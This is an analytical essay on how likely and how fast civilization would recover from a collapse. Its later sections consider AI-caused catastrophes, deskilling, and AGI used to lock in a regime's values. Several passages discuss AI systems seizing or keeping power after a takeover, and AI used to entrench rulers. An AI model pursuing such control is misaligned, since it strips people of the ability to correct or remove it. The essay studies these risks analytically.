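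The biggest danger is errors. If a procedure has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, the whole procedure is right only 67% of the time. At 99.5% per step, this rises to 90%. The harm depends on how quickly a mistake shows. Bad glass cracks the same day, and the maker can try again. A planting date that is a month late could ruin a harvest, and meat preserved at too low a temperature can kill a family with botulism. Storing a copy of Wikipedia and a good set of manuals beside the model would help, because the model could find the relevant page and the reader could check it. Text-only copies of Wikipedia fit easily on a memory card.

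The 80,000 Hours interview quotes a charitable fund that wanted to support "civilizational recovery drills", in which people would try to rebuild key technologies with only the tools and knowledge available to survivors. Dartnell wanted to film something similar on an island, but no broadcaster made the programme. Organisers could run a small version cheaply by giving one group of novices a laptop with an offline model and another a shelf of books, and asking both to make soap, glass and a working lathe.

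Computers would wear out long before a slow recovery was over. Suppose survivors find a million laptops that can run a useful model, and 10% of them fail for good each year. About 5,000 would still work after fifty years, and fewer than 30 after a century. This is optimistic, because it assumes that old machines fail no faster than new ones. Storing some machines unused would slow the wear, but memory chips can lose their data within years without power, so someone would have to charge the machines and recopy the files regularly.

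A model would therefore be most useful to the first generation or two. They could use it to train doctors, smiths and chemists, who could then teach apprentices, and to write manuals that suit local materials. They would need to put the manuals on paper, because good paper would outlast the laptops. A scribe copying 3,000 words a day could finish a 100,000-word manual in about five weeks.

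## How likely is recovery, and how long would it take?

Rodriguez combined her guesses about fuel, knowledge, population and culture into an estimate of how long survivors would take to industrialise again. Her best guess is between 100 and 3,700 years, or between 1,000 and 33,000 if the original industrial revolution happened by luck. She estimates at least a 97% chance that survivors would industrialise again before a natural disaster wiped them out. Both results depend heavily on one input, which she calls very speculative.

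### Rebuilding the estimate

She bases her estimate on how long industrialisation took the first time. Farming began after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, and Britain industrialised in the eighteenth century, so it took a little over 11,000 years. She assumes that survivors would be farming again within years and would then have the same chance of industrialising each year. Her central guess is that industrialising would take 10,000 years on average, with a 90% chance of it taking between 500 and 30,000. In her pessimistic version, the chance of industrialising as early as we did is only one in ten, and the average wait is about 90,000 years.

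She then estimates how much faster survivors would progress than the first farmers did. For each of five factors, she gives a range of multipliers, where 2 means twice as fast and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Influence on speed | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources and leftover goods | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Knowledge in books and objects | 1.1 | 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 | 3 |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 | 10 |
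| Aversion to technology | 0.9 | 1 |
| All five multiplied | 2.7 | 90 |
| All except institutions | 0.54 | 9 |

She writes in a footnote that the overall speed-up comes from "adding up" these figures, but only multiplying them gives her range of 3 to 90. Dividing 10,000 years by 90 and by 2.7 gives a range of about 110 to 3,700 years. Doing the same with 90,000 years gives 1,000 to 33,000 years.

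That range is wider than her guesses justify, because the speed-up is 2.7 only if all five influences are at their worst, and 90 only if all are at their best. If they vary independently and each has a 90% chance of lying within its range, the combined speed-up would probably be between 6.5 and 38, and recovery would take roughly 270 to 1,500 years on average.

The larger problem is the fourth row. Without it, the speed-up is between about 0.5 and 9, so survivors might be no faster than the first farmers. Recovery would then take 1,100 to 18,000 years on the 10,000-year baseline, and 10,000 to 165,000 years on the 90,000-year baseline.

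Rodriguez offers two arguments for a factor of 5 to 10. The first is that institutions and norms often outlast tools, since many modern norms have religious origins and Western governments resemble early Roman ones. The second asks readers to imagine how much faster Europe would have got through the Middle Ages with the scientific method. But people can learn the scientific method from a book, so this argument partly repeats the second row. The Roman example also weakens her case, because Western Europe inherited Roman law and the Roman church and still took about 1,300 years to industrialise after the last emperor in Italy fell. Inherited institutions may well help, but these arguments are not enough to support a factor of five.

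### A race against extinction

To turn these times into probabilities, Rodriguez compares them with the natural risk of extinction, such as from an asteroid or a supervolcano. If survivors industrialise after *T* years on average and their yearly risk of natural extinction is *h*, the chance that industry comes first is

1/(1 + *hT*).

She doesn't give this formula, but it matches the percentages in her table to within about two points. With *T* at 10,000 years and *h* at one in 14,000, *hT* is 0.71 and the chance of recovery is 58%. With *T* at 300,000 years, about as long as our species has existed, and *h* at one in 870,000, *hT* is 0.34 and the chance is 74%. Both percentages match her table.

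Both extinction rates come from a 2019 paper by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, and both are upper limits. If the risk had been one in 14,000 a year, our species would have had less than a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years. The rate of one in 870,000 is based on the much longer record of the genus *Homo*, and she uses it for her headline figure of 97% to 99.99%. At that rate, the chance of recovery is 84% even in the slowest case without the institutions factor, which takes 165,000 years.

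Survivors of a modern collapse might face a higher risk of extinction than early humans did, because they could be living with an engineered disease or a damaged climate and would be worse at foraging. If recovery took 3,700 years on average, they would need a yearly extinction risk below about one in 33,000 to have a 90% chance of recovering before they died out. At a yearly risk of one in 1,000, their chance would be 21%.

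The formula also leaves out the possibility that people survive but never industrialise. It assumes a constant yearly chance of an industrial revolution, so one always happens eventually, however small that chance is, unless extinction comes first. If there were a 10% chance that some obstacle would permanently block industry, the range would fall from 97–99.99% to 87–90%, and more time would not reverse that reduction.

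One such obstacle could be the food trap Rodriguez describes, in which farmers grow barely enough to live on and can't risk a harvest on an untested method, while a small population produces few new ideas. She thinks surviving books would get people out of it. A commenter on her draft adds that people escape poverty only if the economy grows faster than the population, and that more expensive fuel and minerals might prevent this. The commenter also mentions a lasting disease that makes dense settlement impossible, and a catastrophe that destroys the grass family, which includes wheat, rice and maize. The commenter thinks only the farming civilization of the Andes could have managed without grasses.

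Rodriguez has since called her draft outdated, and her worry about extreme warming casts doubt on the calculation's first step, in which farming returns within years. People lived as foragers for most of our species' history. If a hot or unstable climate made farming as hard to restart as it was to start, the relevant figure would be the 74% for a 300,000-year recovery, or 4.5% at the higher extinction rate.

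### Other estimates

Florian Jehn's estimate in *How long until recovery after collapse?* is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He starts with hunter-gatherers and ends with a society like today's rich countries, and adds three stages:

- From foraging to established farming takes about 2,000 years. This is roughly how long it took in the Near East.
- From early farming to a state like medieval England takes about 2,500 years, the figure Wand and Hoyer found for the growth of social complexity.
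- From there to a modern economy takes about 500 years. The share of people working in farming began to fall around 1500, slowly for three centuries and then quickly.

Most survivors would probably still know how to farm, so they could skip the first stage and finish in about 3,000 years. But the sum also leaves out the time between stages. Farming reached central Italy around 5500 BCE, yet the region around Rome did not cross Wand and Hoyer's complexity threshold until 500 BCE. Even if the entire 2,500-year climb came before that, people there had lived in farming villages for 2,500 years before it began. Such gaps are much of the reason Rodriguez's baseline is 10,000 years while Jehn estimates only 3,000 to get from farming to industry.

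Jehn thinks people would likely get back to pre-industrial levels within a few thousand years if the planet was not too badly damaged, because states arose independently in China, Europe and the Americas. He is much less sure that they would get beyond that, and he gives no probability of recovery.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at 95% or more with today's natural resources, and below 90% if people have used up the easily reached fossil fuels. Ord also expects most collapses to be temporary. He argues that isolated peoples have built civilizations independently at least seven times, and that survivors would also have crops, livestock and scrap metal.

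Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk" in the essay collection *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but can't be ruled out.

These four writers may all be right, but their agreement is much closer to one independent opinion than to four, because they worked together. Dartnell supervised Rodriguez's research, MacAskill gave her guidance, and she drew heavily on conversations with Belfield. MacAskill's chapter cites Dartnell and Belfield.

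The most optimistic estimate for recovery from hunter-gatherer levels is about 200 years, from a commenter on Rodriguez's draft. In the first hundred, some city would reach the level of ancient Athens, and in the second, its people would copy the machines and diagrams around them. The commenter argues that invention was slow the first time mainly because rulers preferred monuments, and that rulers who knew they could have cannons in fifty years and bombers in a hundred would pay for research. Another commenter expects most collapsed societies to be well into twentieth-century technology within ten years. That might be true of keeping old tractors running, but making new ones takes steel, rubber, bearings and fuel from a chain of factories, and Hiroshima took about ten years to recover even with help from the rest of Japan.

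Some of the disagreement is about what counts as recovery. Rodriguez writes of regaining current technology, but she estimates the time to an industrial revolution, which would leave people about where Britain was in the early nineteenth century. One reader of her draft took the endpoint to be 1945, when people first had the means to destroy civilization. Britain took more than a century to get from the first point to the second. Adding that time would hardly change a 3,700-year recovery, but it would more than double a 100-year one.

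### A simulated civilization that keeps collapsing

All these estimates concern a single recovery. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Celia Blanco, Jacob Haqq-Misra and George Profitiliotis simulate ten possible futures for 1,000 years each, during which a civilization can collapse many times. Each future begins with a stock of resources and uses up a fixed amount every year. The civilization collapses when the stock runs out, or when a random disaster strikes, which has a fixed yearly chance. It then lies dormant for a set number of years and restarts with a set fraction of the original stock. The researchers mainly measure the active share, meaning the proportion of years in which the civilization has any resources. (They call this the duty cycle.)

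The fourth future, "Living with the Land", has the lowest active share and is simple enough to work out by hand. It starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so the first collapse comes after 240 years. After 100 dormant years, the civilization restarts with a tenth of its original stock, 60 units, which lasts 24 years. This 124-year cycle fits six times into the remaining 760 years, with 16 dormant years left over. The civilization is therefore active for 240 + 6 × 24 = 384 years, or about 38% of the total. Blanco's team ran the simulation 200 times with slightly varied inputs and also got 38%.

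Over a longer period, the share of years in which this civilization is active would fall towards 19%, because the full stock that supports its first 240 years never returns, and afterwards it is active for only 24 years in every 124. Either halving the dormant period to 50 years or doubling the restart stock to 120 units would raise the 1,000-year figure to 48%. The effect is the same because only the ratio of active to dormant years matters once the original stock is gone.

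Two of the ten futures stay active for all 1,000 years, which was certain from the start because the researchers gave them no resource use and no disasters. The researchers say they did not base the values for collapse and recovery on observation, and some are strange. "Living with the Land" is supposed to be a low-impact society living within ecological limits, yet it uses resources faster than any of the other nine.

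The simulation therefore can't show how likely recovery is. Its rules end every collapse after the dormant period. Repeated collapses don't make recovery harder either, since each restart brings back the same fraction of the original stock. The model is more useful for comparing remedies within a given future. It suggests that a society that rebuilds quickly but with few resources will spend much of its history rebuilding.

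### Was the industrial revolution luck?

Industry arose only once without outside examples, and nobody knows how typical that was. Rodriguez points out that we would expect only one case in a connected world, whether industrialisation is easy or hard. By 1760, ships carried goods and ideas between continents, and British machines spread before anyone else could invent their own.

Two earlier economic booms might have led to an industrial revolution. The Roman Empire around the first century CE had a growing population, wide trade, property rights and rising demand for consumer goods. In China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), people used water-powered textile machines and printed with movable type, and iron output rose sharply. The historian Eric Jones considers this the beginning of an industrial revolution. It stalled in the thirteenth century as the Song dynasty fell.

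Economic historians disagree about whether either boom could have kept going. Some think a growing market of people with money to spend was enough, so Rome and Song China were just unlucky. Others stress abundant resources, especially from colonies. A third group thinks Britain needed several rare things at once, including cheap coal, high wages that made it worth replacing workers with machines, and a culture that rewarded invention. Some of them trace the high wages to the Black Death. But the economic historian Gregory Clark found that the gains from the plague disappeared within a century, and Carl Benedikt Frey notes that the plague struck all of Europe while only Britain industrialised. Frey thinks Britain industrialised because its government sided with factory owners against the workers whom machines displaced.

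The timing of the industrial revolution provides a little evidence for the optimistic case. Suppose the average wait between the start of farming and an industrial revolution is either 10,000 or 90,000 years. The actual wait of about 11,000 years is 3.4 times as likely under the shorter average. Someone who started out thinking both averages equally plausible should end up about 77% confident in the shorter one.

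The Americas provide a second trial. MacAskill writes in his notes to *What We Owe the Future* that by 1500 people there had farmed for thousands of years and were not close to industrializing, and that nobody knows when, or if, they would have done so without Europeans. Counting both hemispheres gives one industrial revolution in about 20,000 years of farming. If the survivors of a collapse all lived on one continent, 20,000 years would be a better baseline than 10,000.

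MacAskill nevertheless expects survivors to face fewer barriers than the first farmers, because they would probably still know about industrial processes. They would not have to discover that steam can drive an engine, for example. Jehn makes the related point that Europeans could have built the wheelbarrow long before they did, but lacked the idea. The same was probably true of many simple machines.

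How much this helps depends on why industry was rare. If the main obstacle was invention, a book with a drawing of an engine would remove most of the difficulty, and the 90,000-year baseline would be far too long. If the obstacle was finding a society willing to pay for engines, the drawing might go unused for centuries. Rodriguez treats the baseline and the institutions factor as separate inputs, though they are closely connected. The rarer Britain's institutions were, the more survivors would gain by keeping them, and the longer reindustrialization would take if they lost them. In the lucky-Britain case, a factor of 5 to 10 is therefore probably too small if the institutions survive and much too large if they don't.

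### Would survivors reject technology?

People who blamed technology for killing their ancestors might not want it back. Rodriguez thinks this would slow recovery by a tenth at most, because every surviving group would have to keep refusing it. Countries have rarely refused a technology together. By her count, 26 had banned genetically modified food, which left most of the world free to grow it. A United Nations convention prohibits lasers designed to blind people, so manufacturers developed lasers that dazzle them temporarily. Enforcing a ban worldwide would require weapons and surveillance that a society without industry could not make.

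A group of survivors could probably reject industry for as long as its neighbours did the same. Japan's shoguns kept most foreigners out and restricted gunmaking for more than two centuries, but American warships arrived in 1853, and Japan had a railway by 1872. If there were 50 groups and each independently had a 90% chance of refusing for good, the chance that all of them would do so is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

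But the groups would all remember the same disaster, so their choices would be less independent than this. Even a partial refusal could matter. If the only people near good coal and a navigable river refused to mine the coal, everyone else would have a much harder start.

A 10% slowdown is also an odd way to represent a taboo, because it adds about 370 years to the slowest recovery in Rodriguez's best-guess range but only 11 years to the fastest. A taboo that lasted three centuries would delay either one by up to 300 years, so a 100-year recovery might take 400. That would be a serious delay for the people living through it, but it would hardly change the chance of eventual recovery.

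A reader of Jehn's essay raised the more basic objection that estimates like these assume societies naturally move from foraging to farming to industry, whereas some communities have resisted that path. Rodriguez concedes part of this in a footnote, citing James C. Scott's argument that early farmers lived shorter and worse lives than foragers. But farming spread anyway, largely because farmers had more children and could outnumber their neighbours, so most people's preferences may have mattered less than population growth.

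### Collapsing again

A society that regained industry would eventually be able to make nuclear weapons and engineered diseases again, and might destroy itself with them. It might face this danger before then if old weapons still worked. The first collapse would also be evidence that collapse is more likely than people had thought, as MacAskill shows in his notes to *What We Owe the Future*.

In MacAskill's example, someone is 90% confident that a civilization at our level has a 1% chance of collapsing within a century, and 10% confident that the chance is 40%. The overall chance is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40%, or 4.9%. If a collapse then happens, the pessimistic view accounts for 4 of those 4.9 points, so confidence in it rises to 82%. The chance of a second collapse after recovery is then 0.82 × 40% + 0.18 × 1%, or about 33%. He adds that more realistic starting views would change less.

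Each cycle of collapse and recovery would also deplete resources. Rodriguez thinks there may be enough for one recovery or a few, but she is much less confident that there is enough for many. Each new civilization would burn the most accessible coal its predecessor left, and scrap metal gradually corrodes and scatters.

The two effects make each other worse. The table gives the chance that, after a first collapse, people eventually get through a dangerous industrial era without another collapse. The middle column assumes a 95% chance of recovery after every collapse. In the last column, that chance falls from 95% after the first collapse to 80% after the second, 50% after the third, 20% after the fourth and zero after that. These figures are made up to illustrate the effect of depletion.

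| Chance that each industrial era ends in collapse | Recovery stays equally likely | Recovery gets harder each time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 94% |
| 33% | 93% | 83% |
| 60% | 88% | 62% |

None of the recovery estimates include the risk of collapse, which is at least as important as the difficulty of rebuilding. Depletion hardly matters if industrial societies rarely collapse, because people would seldom need to rebuild. But if they collapse more often than not, a 95% chance of rebuilding each time gives a misleading impression of safety.

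### What kind of society would come back?

Belfield thinks a more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world. In his comment on A Happier World's video, he warns that they might be much worse for future progress than today's.

History gives some support to the worry. According to MacAskill's notes to *What We Owe the Future*, well over three-quarters of all people lived in slavery or serfdom at the end of the eighteenth century, compared with about 0.5% in forced labour or forced marriage today. Fewer than 1% lived in a democracy in the early nineteenth century. Britain began to industrialise while its ships were still carrying enslaved people across the Atlantic, so industry does not depend on freedom. If the institutions that emerged after a collapse were effectively a random draw from those of past farming societies, they would probably be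 worse than those of today's rich democracies.

But survivors would inherit laws, religions and books, including the arguments that abolitionists used, so their values would not be a random draw. Rodriguez relies on this persistence in her factor of 5 to 10, and anyone who accepts that figure should also be fairly hopeful about values. Those who doubt that institutions would survive have reason to expect both a slower recovery and a harsher society afterwards. A commenter on her draft suggests that the catastrophe might do lasting harm by favouring less trusting people, since those who cooperated with strangers might be the first to die. Good evidence for this is lacking, and people often help one another after disasters.

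The same commenter guesses that a global catastrophe of this kind would reduce humanity's long-term prospects by roughly 10%, allowing for the chance that survivors recover with worse values and then lock them into AI. That is a far smaller loss than extinction, but still large for an event that most of the estimates treat as temporary.

Values would have to be much worse to overturn Parfit's claim that killing the last 1% of people is worse than killing the first 99%. The claim holds if survivors can be expected to regain more than half of the prospects they would have had in peace. If they have a 95% chance of regaining industry, the claim fails only if the worlds they rebuild are, on average, less than about 53% as promising as ours. A lasting industrial tyranny could be that bad, but one that fell after a century or two probably would not be.

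## If AI causes a collapse but does not stay in control, is recovery different?

Estimates of the chance of recovery, such as MacAskill's 95% or more, assume that the disaster is over and that nobody is trying to stop the survivors from rebuilding. Published odds of AI "doom" tend to lump together disasters that would fit this assumption and disasters that would not. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who give these odds mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. They may disagree partly because they are picturing different events.

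If people survive, an AI disaster can leave the world in one of three conditions:

- an ordinary collapse, which AI helped to cause but in which it has no further hold over the survivors
- a regime whose rulers use AI to stay in power, perhaps over a society that still has electricity and full shops
- a world in which AI systems themselves hold power

A failed AI takeover could also end in an ordinary collapse. Suppose people defeat the AI systems, but the fighting wrecks the power grid and sets off a nuclear war. The survivors would rebuild much as they would after any other war, unless copies of the defeated systems were still running somewhere or started again when the power came back.

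Permanent control by rulers or AI systems after a collapse can greatly increase the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki calculate the existential risk from an AI-caused catastrophe as *P* × (1 − *Q*), where *P* is the chance of the catastrophe and *Q* is the chance of avoiding permanent loss afterwards. If *P* is 10% and *Q* is 95%, the risk is 0.5%. If half of the catastrophes instead left rulers or AI systems that nobody could ever remove, *Q* would fall to 47.5% and the risk would rise to 5.25%. MacAskill's figure is therefore a reasonable value for *Q* only after an ordinary collapse.

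### Pandemics, wars and blackouts

A team at RAND, an American policy research institute, examined how AI might try to kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. One member of the team writes in Scientific American that this would be very hard, though not impossible. A collapse with survivors would be easier to cause, and AI could contribute to one in several ways.

One way AI could cause a collapse without staying in control is by helping someone create a pandemic. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with language models were about four times as accurate. Four of the sets also had results from experts who had only the internet, and the novices with language models beat them on three.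 The tasks were all done on a computer, and Sienicki and Sienicki caution that better answers do not show that anyone would succeed in a laboratory. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building several layers of defence now, since scientists have already used AI to produce new viruses.

A pandemic would kill people but leave coal, libraries and scrap metal in place whether humans or an AI made it, so most of the evidence on recovery applies unchanged. The main exception is that people who could make one disease might make another. Rodriguez's argument that scattered groups are hard to wipe out assumes they face mostly separate risks, and repeated deliberate attacks would make those risks less separate.

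AI could also make a war more likely or more severe. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight language models what a nuclear-armed state should do in 76 invented crises, putting each question five times. Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of the answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers. All five answers to a question agreed only 43% of the time, so a leader who asked twice could easily get different advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of the decision to use these weapons, but an adviser could still pass on a model's recommendation.

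A nuclear war started on a language model's advice would put as much soot into the sky as one of the same size started on a general's advice. AI would change the survivors' chances of recovery only if it made the war larger, for instance because an arms race over AI had led countries to build many more warheads.

The historical evidence applies least well to collapse through infrastructure failure. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the cost of a scenario in which AI systems destabilise energy supplies, assuming that 5–15% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union goes unmet for three months. That would be a severe economic crisis, but far short of the near-total failure of industry that Rodriguez considered.

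For that to happen, many sectors would have to fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish common-mode failure, in which several services share a weakness and break under the same conditions, from a cascade, in which one failure causes the next, as when a blackout cuts off the phones that repair crews need. A common-mode failure occurred in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Most of the machines were working again within about a week, because the hardware was undamaged and technicians could delete the bad file by hand.

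Recovery from a software failure could therefore be far quicker than recovery from any recorded collapse, as long as repairs finish before food runs out. If repairs took a year, many people would starve, including many of the engineers, and the survivors would be in much the same position as after a pandemic.

### Would people still know how to work without AI?

A bigger difference might be that people had let AI do their work before the collapse and lost the ability to do it themselves. Several recent experiments are relevant to this.

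Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people a series of fraction problems and let half the participants use an AI assistant. They then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of these, against 74% for the control group, and skipped more of them. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and the assistant had helped weak participants avoid exclusion. A second experiment with 585 people fixed this, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who had mostly asked for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between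 them may explain part of this result.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews longer studies. In a trial with about a thousand high-school students, an AI tutor raised scores on maths practice by 48%, but the students then scored 17% lower than the control group in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and caused no detectable loss in the exam. In another experiment, 120 people took a surprise test 45 days after studying, and those who had used a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial in which 52 software developers learned something new with or without AI. Those with AI did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test.

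But Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher on a test a week later. Neither test allowed AI. Most of these students had used AI for explanations. Those who had it write for them lost their advantage in essays once they had to work alone.

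These are mostly studies of people learning something new. Fan separates this from what happens to existing skills, for which the best evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using it routinely. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists objections published by other doctors, including that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection and that the number of adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly.

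Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through about 5,000 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% afterwards, not a significant change. But the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

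People in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, which provided a test of sudden withdrawal. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study that compared programmers' work in the four days before and after. The quantity and quality of their output did not change significantly, although they closed fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT, and *AI and jobs* (2025) notes that some experiments have also found that AI can hinder junior developers. But ChatGPT was only about four months old, so few people could have lost much skill by relying on it.

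These studies give good reason to think that people learn less when AI does the work for them, but only weak evidence that experts lose what they already know. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say how AI is affecting the skills of whole populations. Studies of fractions and colonoscopies are also poor evidence about farming, which matters most to survivors in the first year. Smallholders who plough and plant without AI would still know how to farm if it disappeared.

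### Shared models and scarce chips

In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. They could do this because the grid still had manual switches and the staff knew how to use them. A grid whose operators relied on an AI model in a data centre would be harder to restart, since the data centre would need power from the grid.

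The risk grows if banks, railways and power companies all rely on the same few models. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that safeguards which look separate can fail together if they depend on the same infrastructure. Suppose a hospital has three backup systems, each with a 10% chance of failing in an emergency. If the failures are independent, all three fail one time in a thousand. If all three need the same AI model, and that model has a 2% chance of being unavailable, the chance that all three fail is at least 2%, or twenty times as high.

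Chips are another weak point. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the great majority of the world's most advanced chips. The machines that print the finest patterns on them come from a single Dutch company, ASML, and each contains roughly 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. A war over Taiwan could stop most production of advanced chips without any wider collapse. After a global collapse, new AI chips would probably be among the last products to return, because making them depends on nearly every other industry.

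A shortage of AI chips would not necessarily hold back the rest of the economy. Power stations and factories mostly use older kinds of chips, which many more companies can make, and both existed before chips did. The shortage would do serious harm only if nobody could run the power stations without AI.

### How quickly would the old skills disappear?

If a collapse happened in the next few years, many people could still do their jobs without AI. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so almost everyone over thirty learned their job without it, and many offices still have the procedures they used before.

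This advantage will shrink if new workers learn only to supervise AI. Suppose this happens in some trade from now on, and people work for 40 years. Three-quarters of the workforce could still do the job without AI after ten years, half after twenty, and almost nobody after forty. A catastrophe that killed 90% of people would cut the number of skilled workers to a tenth, while twenty years of reliance on AI would only halve it. Reliance would be decisive only after something like a full working lifetime, or in trades that had few experts to begin with.

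AI could also speed up rebuilding. After a software failure or a pandemic that left the grid running, AI in surviving data centres could help engineers trace faults and biologists develop vaccines. After a deeper collapse, survivors might have only the models on salvaged laptops. In the milder disasters, this help could easily outweigh the loss of skills, at least if repairs did not depend on the AI that caused the disaster.

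### Building dangerous AI again

A society that recovered completely could build advanced AI again and face the same danger. Suppose that each time a society does this, it has a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe, a 10% chance of an ordinary collapse and an 80% chance of coming through safely. Suppose also that survivors of a collapse have a 95% chance of recovering, and count failure to recover as an existential catastrophe. The chance *x* that a society developing advanced AI eventually suffers one is then

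*x* = 0.10 + 0.10 × (0.05 + 0.95*x*),

which gives about 11.6%. For people who have just been through a collapse, the chance is 0.05 + 0.95*x*, or about 16%. That is three times the 5% chance that they never recover, because most of the remaining danger comes from meeting AI again.

The danger could be smaller or greater the next time. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on it.

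| Chance of existential catastrophe and of collapse, each time after the first | Chance that survivors' descendants suffer an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% each | 10% |
| 10% each | 16% |
| 20% each | 30% |

People might be more careful after a disaster. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, although nine countries now have them. But survivors could learn from an AI disaster only if they knew that AI had caused it. After a pandemic, perhaps nobody would know that a language model had helped someone make the pathogen. Any advice a model gave during a nuclear crisis would be secret, and the records might be destroyed in the war.

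The idea behind today's AI is also much easier to preserve than the research on making it safe. Readers could learn from a single surviving magazine that people once trained very large neural networks on text and that it worked. The safety research fills thousands of papers, most of them stored only on computers, and a fairly small number of researchers hold the related tacit knowledge. It would be cheap to print the main findings on acid-free paper and send copies to libraries in many countries.

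Chips would return slowly, which would give a recovering society time to prepare for advanced AI. People had time before the collapse too, but hardly anyone worked on AI safety for most of the seventy-five years between the first transistor and ChatGPT. Survivors who still had the warnings about AI would at least know to use the time to prepare.

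## How could AI keep a regime or a set of values in place?

People living under a regime armed with advanced AI would have an opponent, unlike the survivors of an ordinary collapse. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in detail that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people can do, could let people build a regime or other institution that pursues almost any chosen aim for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

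This is a claim about what would be feasible. They don't argue that anyone is likely to do it, or that it would be possible as soon as AGI arrives. The argument has three parts:

- People could record a set of aims in great detail and preserve the record without errors.
- AGI systems could interpret those aims, carry them out and check one another for signs of change.
- A power that already dominated the world could use these systems to stop anyone from overthrowing it.

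Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about preserving records and staying dominant are solid. They are less sure that AI systems would remain faithful, because they can't rule out every source of change. They are most confident that a regime could keep its values in place for millions of years on Earth, since one that gave up growth and new technology could avoid most situations that might alter them.

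### What has ended regimes before

Finnveden and colleagues examine whether each of the usual reasons governments fall would still apply. The table lists these reasons with the proposed remedies.

| What has ended regimes | How AGI might remove the danger | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers age and die | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people from ageing | Rulers who live for centuries could change their minds |
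| Soldiers or officials change sides, or crowds revolt | AI systems replace the soldiers and officials | Hackers or insiders take over the AI systems |
| Foreign powers invade, or set a tempting example | One power dominates the world, or the major powers sign a treaty that AI systems enforce | Rivals refuse to submit or sign |
| New technologies and ideas shift power or beliefs | The regime stays far ahead of everyone else, or stops research | A rival that continues its research overtakes the regime |
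| Natural disasters | The regime keeps backups in many places and has power that doesn't depend on sunlight | A disaster strikes the whole world at once |

Foreign rivals are the hardest threat for a regime to remove. A government could replace its own soldiers and close its own laboratories, but it could end a foreign rivalry only by defeating its rivals or getting their consent. It also couldn't safely stop research while it had rivals.

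One unsolved danger matters a great deal because the yearly chances of exit add up. Suppose a regime has a 1% chance each year of ending with its ruler's death, 1% of falling to a revolt, 0.5% of falling to a foreign power and 0.5% of giving way to new ideas or technologies. Its total is about 3%, and half of such regimes end within 23 years. If AI removed every danger except foreign powers, half would still end within 139 years. (These figures are invented.)

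The same arithmetic may reconcile two claims about the death of rulers. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg, who studies long-term risks, calculated that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people didn't age. Both can be true if other dangers remove most dictators before old age does. Longer life would therefore do little to prolong a regime that had not also dealt with revolts and rivals.

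### Preserving the aims

Founders of states and religions have usually tried to bind their successors with written texts, which don't cover everything. Nobody can ask the writers of the Bible what they think of a technology they never saw. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AGI system could answer such questions if it had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. If scientists learn to copy a human brain in software, a regime could store the founders' minds and consult them. These methods could preserve almost any aim, such as reverence for one religion, a ban on certain weapons, or a rule that all major decisions be democratic.

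Stored files pick up errors, but majority voting among copies can make them extremely rare. Suppose each copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) has a 1% chance of being wrong. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

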